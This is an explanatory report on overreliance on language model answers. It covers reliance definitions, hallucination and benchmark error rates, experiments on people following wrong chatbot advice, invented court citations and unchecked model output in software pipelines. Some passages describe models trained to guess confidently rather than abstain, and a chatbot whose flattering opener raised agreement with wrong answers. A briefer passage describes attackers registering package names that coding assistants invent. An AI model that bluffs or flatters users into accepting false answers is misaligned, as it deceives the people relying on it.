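# Overreliance on language model outputs: verification, grounding, confidence thresholds and the limits of drift detection

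## Overreliance and the terms needed to discuss it

Overreliance on a language model means accepting or acting on its answer when the answer is wrong. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible replies to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as does much software in which another program uses the reply before any person reads it.

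Haber's *Yapay zekanın verdiği yanıtlar ne kadar doğru?* (2026), a broadcaster's report on false answers from AI systems, describes a 67-year-old farmer in Turkey who asked one how to deal with the weeds in his sesame field. It recommended a herbicide, and he sprayed the field without asking an expert or consulting an official source. The active ingredient kills sesame, and he lost the crop on about 25 dönüm (roughly 2.5 hectares). The story rests on one broadcaster's account, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence. Overreliance here refers to the farmer acting on the answer without checking it, not to the system giving a false one.

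### Reliance, appropriate and otherwise

Much of the research on reliance uses the judge-advisor framework, an experimental set-up in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this set-up lets researchers treat reliance as a yes-or-no decision, in which the judge either accepts at least part of the advice or rejects it. Because the advice can be correct or incorrect, there are four possible outcomes. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on chatbots used for information search, defines the two terms the same way. Appropriate reliance covers the other two outcomes and requires a person both to accept correct advice and to reject incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate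 Reliance* (2026) describes it as an ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart and act on the difference.

The numbers in the table below are invented. Two users, Ada and Ben, ask a model the same 100 questions, and it answers 80 correctly.

| | Answer is right (80) | Answer is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts it** | Appropriate reliance: Ada 56, Ben 68 | Overreliance: Ada 14, Ben 2 |
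| **User rejects it** | Underreliance: Ada 24, Ben 12 | Appropriate reliance: Ada 6, Ben 18 |

Ada and Ben each accept 70 answers, so a log of their clicks would show the same acceptance rate. But Ada accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers (70%), while Ben accepts 2 (10%). Ada also accepts 70% of the right answers, so her decisions are unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Nobody can see this from the log without knowing which 20 answers were wrong.

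A third user, Cleo, accepts every answer the model gives, including all the wrong ones. She still handles 80 of the 100 answers correctly, compared with 62 for Ada and 86 for Ben. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, some researchers don't measure overreliance or underreliance, only whether a person does better with an AI system than alone. Cleo could easily pass that test despite overrelying on the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* makes the same objection: a user who follows an accurate system on every decision may perform well, but is merely complying with it.

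*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which overreliance occurs only if the user's first decision was right, the AI advice was wrong, and the user switched. This helps in an experiment because it isolates the cases in which the advice made things worse. It fits everyday use less well. The farmer had no herbicide in mind, as far as anyone knows, and most people who ask a chatbot a factual question do so because they do not know the answer. The strict definition would exclude nearly all of them, so the broader one is more useful outside the laboratory.

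*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that accepting an incorrect answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, at least for ASHAs, India's community health workers. A health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, and the patient gets the existing standard of care, whereas one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify*, by contrast, warns that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance. The disagreement seems to depend on what the person can fall back on, since rejecting a correct answer does little harm when a supervisor is nearby and much more when there is nobody else to ask.

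Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is an act. *The Decision to Verify* treats trust as a predictor of reliance, but one can occur without the other. Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, separate three things that they find earlier research often conflates: skepticism (recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking), verification (using one or more sources to check it) and reliance (using it in a decision). For example, an employee with ten minutes left might doubt a sales figure from a chatbot but paste it into her presentation without checking it. She is skeptical, but if the figure is wrong, she has overrelied. A questionnaire about her trust in chatbots would probably not reveal this.

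### Accuracy, faithfulness and hallucination

So far, "right" and "wrong" have referred to factual accuracy, which is agreement between a statement and the facts. Faithfulness is agreement between a statement and a given source, whether or not the source is true. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in the summer and early autumn of 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a news report on the results, several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly rate of asylum support in the United Kingdom, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. If a chatbot copied £8.86 correctly from an old web page, its answer would be faithful to the page but inaccurate.

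Conversely, a model can add a claim that may well be true but is unfaithful to the reference text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that does not appear in the reference text.

A correct answer can also become wrong without any change to the model. TRT Haber reports that on 15 September 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, still named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

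"Hallucination" is a looser term than either. Alansari and Luqman define it as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, which covers failures of both accuracy and faithfulness. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it more narrowly for plausible falsehoods. The narrower sense is safer when discussing overreliance, because a farmer or a patient is harmed by false statements, not by unsupported ones that happen to be true. Readers need to know which sense a product's maker is using to interpret a claim that the product has a low hallucination rate.

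Why does a model state falsehoods so fluently? Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of a large collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns them well. A particular person's birthday follows no pattern, and if the text gave it rarely or never, many dates look about equally likely to the model, all of them in good English. The paper turns this into mathematics by way of a sorting task. Take an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. Then, apart from correction terms that are small in the relevant cases,

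error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

If nothing in the training text distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, a model must do badly both at sorting the true from the false and at generating true ones. Consequently, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

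That bound applies to the raw model, which could in principle learn afterwards to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who optimise for test scores reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, appeared in *Nature* in May.

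False answers differ in how consistently a model repeats them. Kalai's team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and received 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although he was born in autumn. This is random fabrication: the model makes up a new answer each time, and a user who asks twice will notice. A persistent error is a false answer that a model keeps giving even when the question is repeated or reworded, so asking twice makes it look more reliable. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists poor logical reasoning and common misconceptions as sources of error alongside hallucination, and a misconception that thousands of web pages repeat is likely to produce a persistent error. Some cases fall in between. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", ten independent trials produced only the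 answers 2 and 3, although the correct answer is 1.

### How the security community defined the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation whose lists of the main software risks many developers use as a checklist. Its first list for language model applications had a separate entry for overreliance, *LLM09*. According to that entry, harm arises when "people or systems" trust erroneous information from a model without oversight or confirmation. In the 2025 list, the entry with the same number is *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. It defines the risk as false or misleading output that appears credible, and describes overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the consequences worse.

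In the first list, overreliance occurs only when a person or program accepts a false answer, whereas misinformation in the 2025 list exists as soon as the model produces one. The 2025 definition of overreliance also mentions only users who fail to verify, while the first version included "systems". This smaller change may matter as much. The advice to developers changed less. The first list begins with reviewing outputs and comparing several responses to the same prompt, while the 2025 list begins with retrieval, or supplying the model with documents to answer from. Both recommend cross-checking against trusted external sources, and the newer list adds that human reviewers need training to avoid overreliance themselves.

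There is a decent case for the new arrangement, because a developer has far more control over what a model produces than over what a customer does with it, and can test outputs without observing anyone. But when a model gives fewer false answers, its users don't necessarily accept fewer of them. If Cleo, who accepts everything, gets a much better model that errs on 5 questions in 100, she accepts 5 false answers, while Ben accepted 2 with his worse model. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the worry that if systems become accurate often enough, people may stop checking altogether.

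One attack scenario in the 2025 entry shows that both halves still matter. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Attackers find the invented names that come up most often, publish malicious packages under those names, and wait for developers to install them. The attack works only if the same invented name recurs across requests and a developer installs the package without finding out where it came from.

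### How often leading models are wrong

The answer depends heavily on what a test counts as an error. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark launched in October 2026, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for an abstention, a rule that Artificial Analysis (2025) set out for the first version. Under this rule, a guess raises the expected score only if the model has a better than even chance of being right.

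Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference implies that it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a "hallucination rate" of 11%. These figures imply that it answers roughly 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gives no full answer to the rest. The most accurate model therefore gives more than four times as many wrong answers as the model with the best net score, because it attempts far more of the questions it cannot answer.

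Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and failed to answer about 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 69%. This is about three times the share of all its responses that were wrong, and the two figures should not be confused. The 22% does not carry over to everyday questions, because the benchmark's makers removed questions that had become too easy for current models.

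NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used a different idea of error. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. To succeed, a chatbot had to correct the premise, and on average the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. Because every question was based on a false narrative, the remaining quarter doesn't measure how often chatbots make false statements in general. Full Fact's criteria are broader still, covering transparency about sources and balance on civic questions as well as factuality, so an answer can give the right figure and still not meet them.

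### Four safeguards

People who build or use these systems have four common ways to guard against a wrong answer, and each addresses a different question. Verification tests the answer against evidence whose errors do not depend on how the answer was produced. For the farmer, this would have meant reading the herbicide's label or calling an agronomist to find out whether the product kills sesame. Grounding has the model answer from retrieved documents, usually with citations, and the question is then whether the documents support the recommendation. A confidence threshold releases an answer only if its confidence score is high enough, so the question is how likely the answer is to be correct according to that score. Drift detection compares a system's current behaviour with an earlier baseline to determine whether it has changed. If the chatbot had been recommending the same unsuitable herbicide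 to sesame growers all season, drift detection would have found no change.

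## Why people accept answers without checking them

Most people who accept a wrong answer from a chatbot could have checked it, just as the farmer could have read the herbicide's label before he sprayed. Psychologists have begun to measure how often people accept wrong answers, mostly by giving them an assistant whose errors the experimenters control. The rates are high, but it is less clear what they imply about everyday use, because everyday assistants are right much more often than the ones in these experiments.

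### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 participants made a total of 9,593 attempts at seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle in the test has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

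In the first experiment, some participants worked alone, while others had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) next to each puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short rationale each time. The puzzles that got the wrong answer were chosen at random, so a difference in participants' accuracy between the two kinds of trial must come from the advice.

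The 359 participants came to a university laboratory. Those who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 compared with working alone (the abstract gives the loss as 15). The chatbot averages include the trials, nearly half of the total, in which participants never opened the chat.

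Reports of this work give two figures for how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, 73% and about 80%. The first is the rate across all three experiments (73.2%), and the second is the rate in the first experiment alone (79.8%). Both cover only the trials on which the participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. Across all three experiments, participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle on 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw giving the 80% figure with its condition. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* includes an Ars Technica passage that gives the 73.2% figure without the condition, which makes it sound like a share of all trials. In the first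 experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the trials on which the chatbot would give a wrong answer, so they consulted it and followed that answer on about 42% of all such trials.

Even the 79.8% is too high as a measure of the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and participants who worked alone missed 54% of the puzzles, so many of those who gave the chatbot's answer would presumably have made the same mistake without it. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the trials where participants opened it, the loss on those trials was about 27 points.

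Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

### Questions that few people can answer

The main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) was whether people declined to answer when they didn't know, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text seldom mentions so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer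 blank.

In the first experiment, participants could put the question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers from the model, and used stored answers from then on. In the next three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Participants had to ask for the advice in every experiment except the last, where it appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results.

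| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know": without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | No | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b (stored answers) | No | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2 (confidence ratings) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 (payment reminders) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
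| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

"I don't know" responses fell sharply in every row, but the fall in correct answers is perhaps more striking. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their own knowledge, they would have given more wrong answers but no fewer right ones, so some of them must have dropped an answer that they knew or could have worked out. Participants in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it.

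Payment changed behaviour somewhat. Participants asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six in Experiment 3, compared with 5.27 without payment) and gave more correct answers when they had AI. They also declined to answer a little more often in Experiments 3 and 4. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" responses, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments.

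In Experiment 3, the paid participants with AI still lost money. They answered 16% of the questions correctly and declined 8%, so they must have answered about 76% wrongly. They gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, an average loss of 6 cents a question. Participants without AI lost about half a cent a question, mainly because they declined many questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

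### Fluency and warmth

Marcoccia and her colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, because all the advice was fluent. They mention two other explanations that fit equally well: people may trust the AI, or having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one. A direct test would give some people a wrong answer in fluent wording and others the same answer in clumsy wording.

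Some indirect evidence supports the fluency account. Reviewing earlier experiments, Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can increase people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas source citations and noticeable inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. They suggest that an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. *The Decision to Verify* cites work by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Shaw and Nave's chatbot also gave a rationale with every answer, so part of the effect they found may have come from the rationale.

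In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, while others saw a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep talking. Participants who saw the warm chatbot had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as those who saw the neutral one (p = .030).

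This evidence is modest. Warmth did not significantly change how often people checked answers or how often they were right. The estimated effect on agreement with *correct* answers was almost as large, though it just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the warm one, and a comparison with a colder chatbot might have shown a bigger difference.

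### Who decides to check

The same experiment recorded checking directly, whereas earlier work had mostly relied on people's own reports. Each page had a button that opened a web search, participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one non-AI website for every question, 63 visited none for any question, and only 54 checked some answers but not others.

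Participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. They visited non-AI sites somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but their sense of difficulty was a poor guide. People who judged a question too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who said they knew the topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer.

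Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of not checking. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer non-AI websites, used fewer other AI tools, and agreed with more wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Both teams treat trust as something people had before the task, which is probably mostly right. But both gave the trust questionnaire after the task, so participants' responses may have been influenced by their experience with the chatbot a few minutes earlier.

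The 63 people who never checked may still have had doubts, like the employee with the sales figure. Blanchard's team looked for evidence of such doubts in earlier research, particularly on advisors that an organisation stands behind, such as an airline's service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. All 18 studies in the team's table look at reliance, but six look at verification and only two look at skepticism. Researchers usually infer that skepticism has risen because reliance has fallen. They therefore don't yet know whether people are more or less skeptical of an organisation's chatbot than of its ordinary website.

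The review contains evidence that general skepticism isn't enough. In one experiment, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not weaken the influence of particular false claims. A person can agree that chatbots make mistakes and still see nothing wrong with a particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues also point to research on ordinary conversation, in which people seldom assess whether a cooperative partner is telling the truth unless something prompts them to.

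### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The evidence that people skip checking because they lack time is weaker than one might expect. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of 485 participants a 30-second limit for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% under the limit. But people with the limit did not open the chat more often (49.9% of trials, compared with 53.9% without the limit), and they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often (72.3%, compared with 74.6%).

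Time pressure mainly hurt participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer. In the pooled data, participants with a time limit rejected a wrong answer and found the right one on only 6.2% of the trials where they had consulted a wrong chatbot. A model of the same data indicates that time pressure favours following a wrong answer over successfully rejecting it, but the result is only just significant (p = .044). A 30-second limit on a logic puzzle is also a poor substitute for the time pressure of a working day, when checking a source would take ten minutes.

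In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants were offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When these participants consulted wrong advice, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

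Payment and feedback raised participants' accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, and from 42.4% to 64.2% on the puzzle without a chatbot. Wrong advice therefore left participants about 12 points below their unaided accuracy without payment and feedback, and about 19 points below it with them. Each person had only one unaided puzzle, so these gaps are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

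Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two made people reject more wrong answers. Marcoccia and her colleagues paid for accuracy without giving feedback and found smaller changes. This hints that feedback matters more, but the tasks were too different for a firm comparison, because reasoning can expose a wrong answer to a puzzle but not a wrong answer about the colour of a cartoon turtle. Outside the laboratory, users often get no feedback on an answer they haven't checked.

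### Automation bias and a good track record

People overrelied on machines long before chatbots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated aids in aircraft cockpits, introduced the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing other information. This bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite contradictory evidence, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a fire warning that the other instruments don't support. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

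Accepting a false answer from a chatbot resembles a commission error, except that a pilot has other instruments in view and a chatbot user often has nothing to compare the answer with. Someone makes an omission error when they ask a chatbot to look over a report, get no objections and conclude that the report is sound. Marcoccia and colleagues connect their payment results to the older research on these errors, in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of them when they had to answer for their accuracy. Shaw and Nave prefer a new term, "cognitive surrender", for when people stop reasoning and adopt the AI's answer as their own. But their experiments record which answers people gave, so they can't easily distinguish someone who stopped thinking from someone who thought about it and decided that the chatbot was probably right.

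Research on automation also suggests that people check less as their trust grows, so a long run of correct answers would itself reduce checking. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time and a careful new user checks its first 20 answers. The chance that she finds no error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Most such users would therefore find no errors and have little reason to keep checking. Once they stop, any false answer that causes no visible trouble also looks correct to them.

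None of the experiments here tests this properly. Shaw and Nave observed each person over seven puzzles and list the effect of repeated use as an open question. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33), as the account predicts, but people who trust chatbots would use them more anyway. Studies that follow the same users for months would be much more informative.

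### Is it irrational to defer?

Following a source that is usually right is often sensible, even for someone who never checks it. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where the system is statistically better than the person.

Their own numbers support the point more strongly than one might expect. If the assistant is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, access to it changes their accuracy by

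25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*) percentage points.

Using the assistant raises the average score whenever the assistant is right more than about 36% of the time. Participants whose assistant was right only half the time got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people treated it the same way, the gain would be about 21 percentage points.

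Marcoccia and her colleagues argue that their design rules this defence out, because advice that is nearly always wrong cannot be worth deferring to. The argument is not convincing as it stands, because whether deferring is reasonable depends on what the participants could know, and nobody told them that the advice was bad or which model it came from. Better-known models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed the hardest question when the researchers tested them, but were often right on the rest. A participant who assumed that the assistant was about as good as the one on her phone was making a fair guess. The paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that rating is roughly a probability, their mistake was to be so confident. Given that confidence, they were right to answer, because under the payment rule answering pays whenever the chance of being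 right is above one half.

The defence has limits too. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 92.7% of the correct answers they consulted and 79.8% of the wrong ones, which puts them much closer to Cleo, who accepts everything, than to Ben, who accepts most right answers and few wrong ones. And their puzzles were unusually easy to check. Anyone who adds a 10-cent ball to a bat that costs a dollar more gets $1.20, not $1.10. Deference makes most sense when checking is expensive, and here it took a few seconds of arithmetic. (Whether a check is worth its cost in general depends on how often the system errs and how much an error costs.)

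An experiment with deliberately wrong advice can show that the advice causes mistakes, because chance decides who receives it or when. It cannot show how often people make such mistakes in everyday use. The share of all answers that are wrong and that a person accepts anyway is

share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that the person accepts.

The experimenters choose how often the assistant is wrong and measure only how often people accept its wrong answers. The number of errors people accept depends on both rates. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, they accept 4 errors in every 100 answers from an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, and 16 from one that is wrong 20% of the time.

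The second number may not carry over either. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Marcoccia's team did not record whether theirs looked anything up. People at work can consult a colleague and may have a reputation to protect, which would lower the figure. A long record of good answers could raise it, and Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right. Shaw described his experiments to Dolan as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use, which seems to fit both projects.

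### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Lawyers cite earlier cases to support their arguments, and a language model asked for such cases may invent one, complete with parties and a docket number. Looking the case up would expose the invention, so if the citation reaches a judge, almost certainly nobody on the filing side looked it up.

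The problem became widely known in 2023, when a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of such matters. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, with some exceptions. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026). That is roughly triple the total of about 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave for the end of December 2025.

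The database counts decisions, not sanctions, because some courts only issue a warning. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge dealt with but did not write about. Other lists use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

These figures can't give a rate of overreliance, because nobody knows how many people used AI to write filings or how many of them checked the citations. The growth also doesn't show that people have become more careless, since more people now use AI to write filings, and judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for. Opposing lawyers also have a strong incentive to check, so a false citation is more likely to be discovered in a filing than in, say, an office memo. Many similar errors elsewhere probably go unnoticed.

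Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 such errors in court filings. About 53% were cases that do not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Nonexistent cases may be the largest group partly because a search is enough to detect them, whereas detecting a misdescription requires reading the real case.

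People without a lawyer account for 60% of the American cases in the same analysis, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) says they are the majority worldwide too. Many of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or where to look one up. That doesn't explain why lawyers fail to check, since they have a professional duty to do so.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes an extreme example, *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute in New York. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. By his own account, he had found cases through an internet search, run the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, he filed a response with another false citation, then a proposed reply brief with another invented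 case. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. The laboratory payments of 10 or 20 cents were too small to show whether higher stakes would make people check. This lawyer did not check even under threat of sanctions, but the database would not include any lawyer whom the same threat had made careful.

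## Why software accepts answers without checking them

A person who accepts a wrong answer has usually at least read it. When a language model's output goes straight into another program, often nobody reads it, and the program makes only the checks that its developers wrote. Those checks mostly concern the form of the output. (OWASP's first list allowed for this when it said that "people or systems" can trust a false answer.)

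### From a reply to an input

Developers connect models to other software in several ways. A model may read a document and fill in a database record, or write code that a computer runs. It may produce a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something, such as send an email or move money. An agent is a system in which a model keeps using tools until it finishes a task. Agents can save notes in a memory for later sessions and send messages to one another.

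Suppose a British company uses a model to read its supplier contracts and record the last day it can cancel each one. One contract runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027 and gives the deadline as 04/03/2027, meaning 4 March. The model reads the date the American way and returns 2027-04-03, or 3 April. The record is in JSON, a text format for passing data between programs. The receiving program checks it against a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each can hold, then applies two rules of its own.

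| Check | What it would reject | Deadline of 2027-04-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Text that is not valid JSON | Passes |
| Required fields | A record with no deadline | Passes |
| Type | "Early April", or 31 April | Passes |
| Range | A date outside the contract's term | Passes |
| Permission | A record from a program with no right to add one | Passes |

The five checks would accept either the recorded date or the correct one, because none of them compares the date with the wording of the contract. The range check accepts any of the 730 days in the contract's term, and only one of those is right. Another program later sends a reminder on 20 March, two weeks before the recorded deadline but 16 days after the real one. The error may go unnoticed until next year's invoice arrives.

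A payment program checks that the account exists and that the agent is allowed to pay from it, but not that the company owes the money. Notes in an agent's memory and messages between agents are often plain text, so there may be no format to check.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between valid form and correct content by giving 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, returned a valid record 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference answer, and 46.9% of its records were right in every detail. In one example, a model lists someone's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supports only "country music artist", and any schema that simply requires text will accept both.

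Exact matching gives no credit to a model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American", or that lists the right items in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scores 86.9%. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and their company's own model is in the test. The gap is still too large for scoring alone to explain. The benchmark compares values with the supplied text, so it measures faithfulness to that text, not factual accuracy.

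### Errors in chains

Many systems pass a result through several steps. If a task needs ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, then the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Forty percent of tasks would contain at least one error. Getting 95% of tasks right would require each step to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Errors in real chains are seldom independent. If all ten steps fail on the same 5% of tasks, perhaps because those contracts are badly scanned, 95% of tasks succeed. If no task has more than one error, the errors are spread over half of the tasks, and only 50% succeed. Each step is right 95% of the time in both cases, so per-step accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often the whole chain succeeds. Hard documents tend to be hard at every step, so the 60% figure is probably too low for many systems. But errors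 that occur together also make the steps poor checks on each other. For example, a second model that also reads 04/03 the American way won't catch the first model's mistake.

Later steps can also correct errors. If they repair half of them, each step in effect fails 2.5% of the time, and about 78% of tasks succeed. Some errors also do no harm to the result. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring agents' actions, notes that mistakes in intermediate steps don't always make the task fail immediately.

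In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or incorrect claims, with lower being better. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The score is an average over an answer's claims, so an agent can lower it by deleting a doubtful claim instead of correcting it. This may explain part of the improvement.

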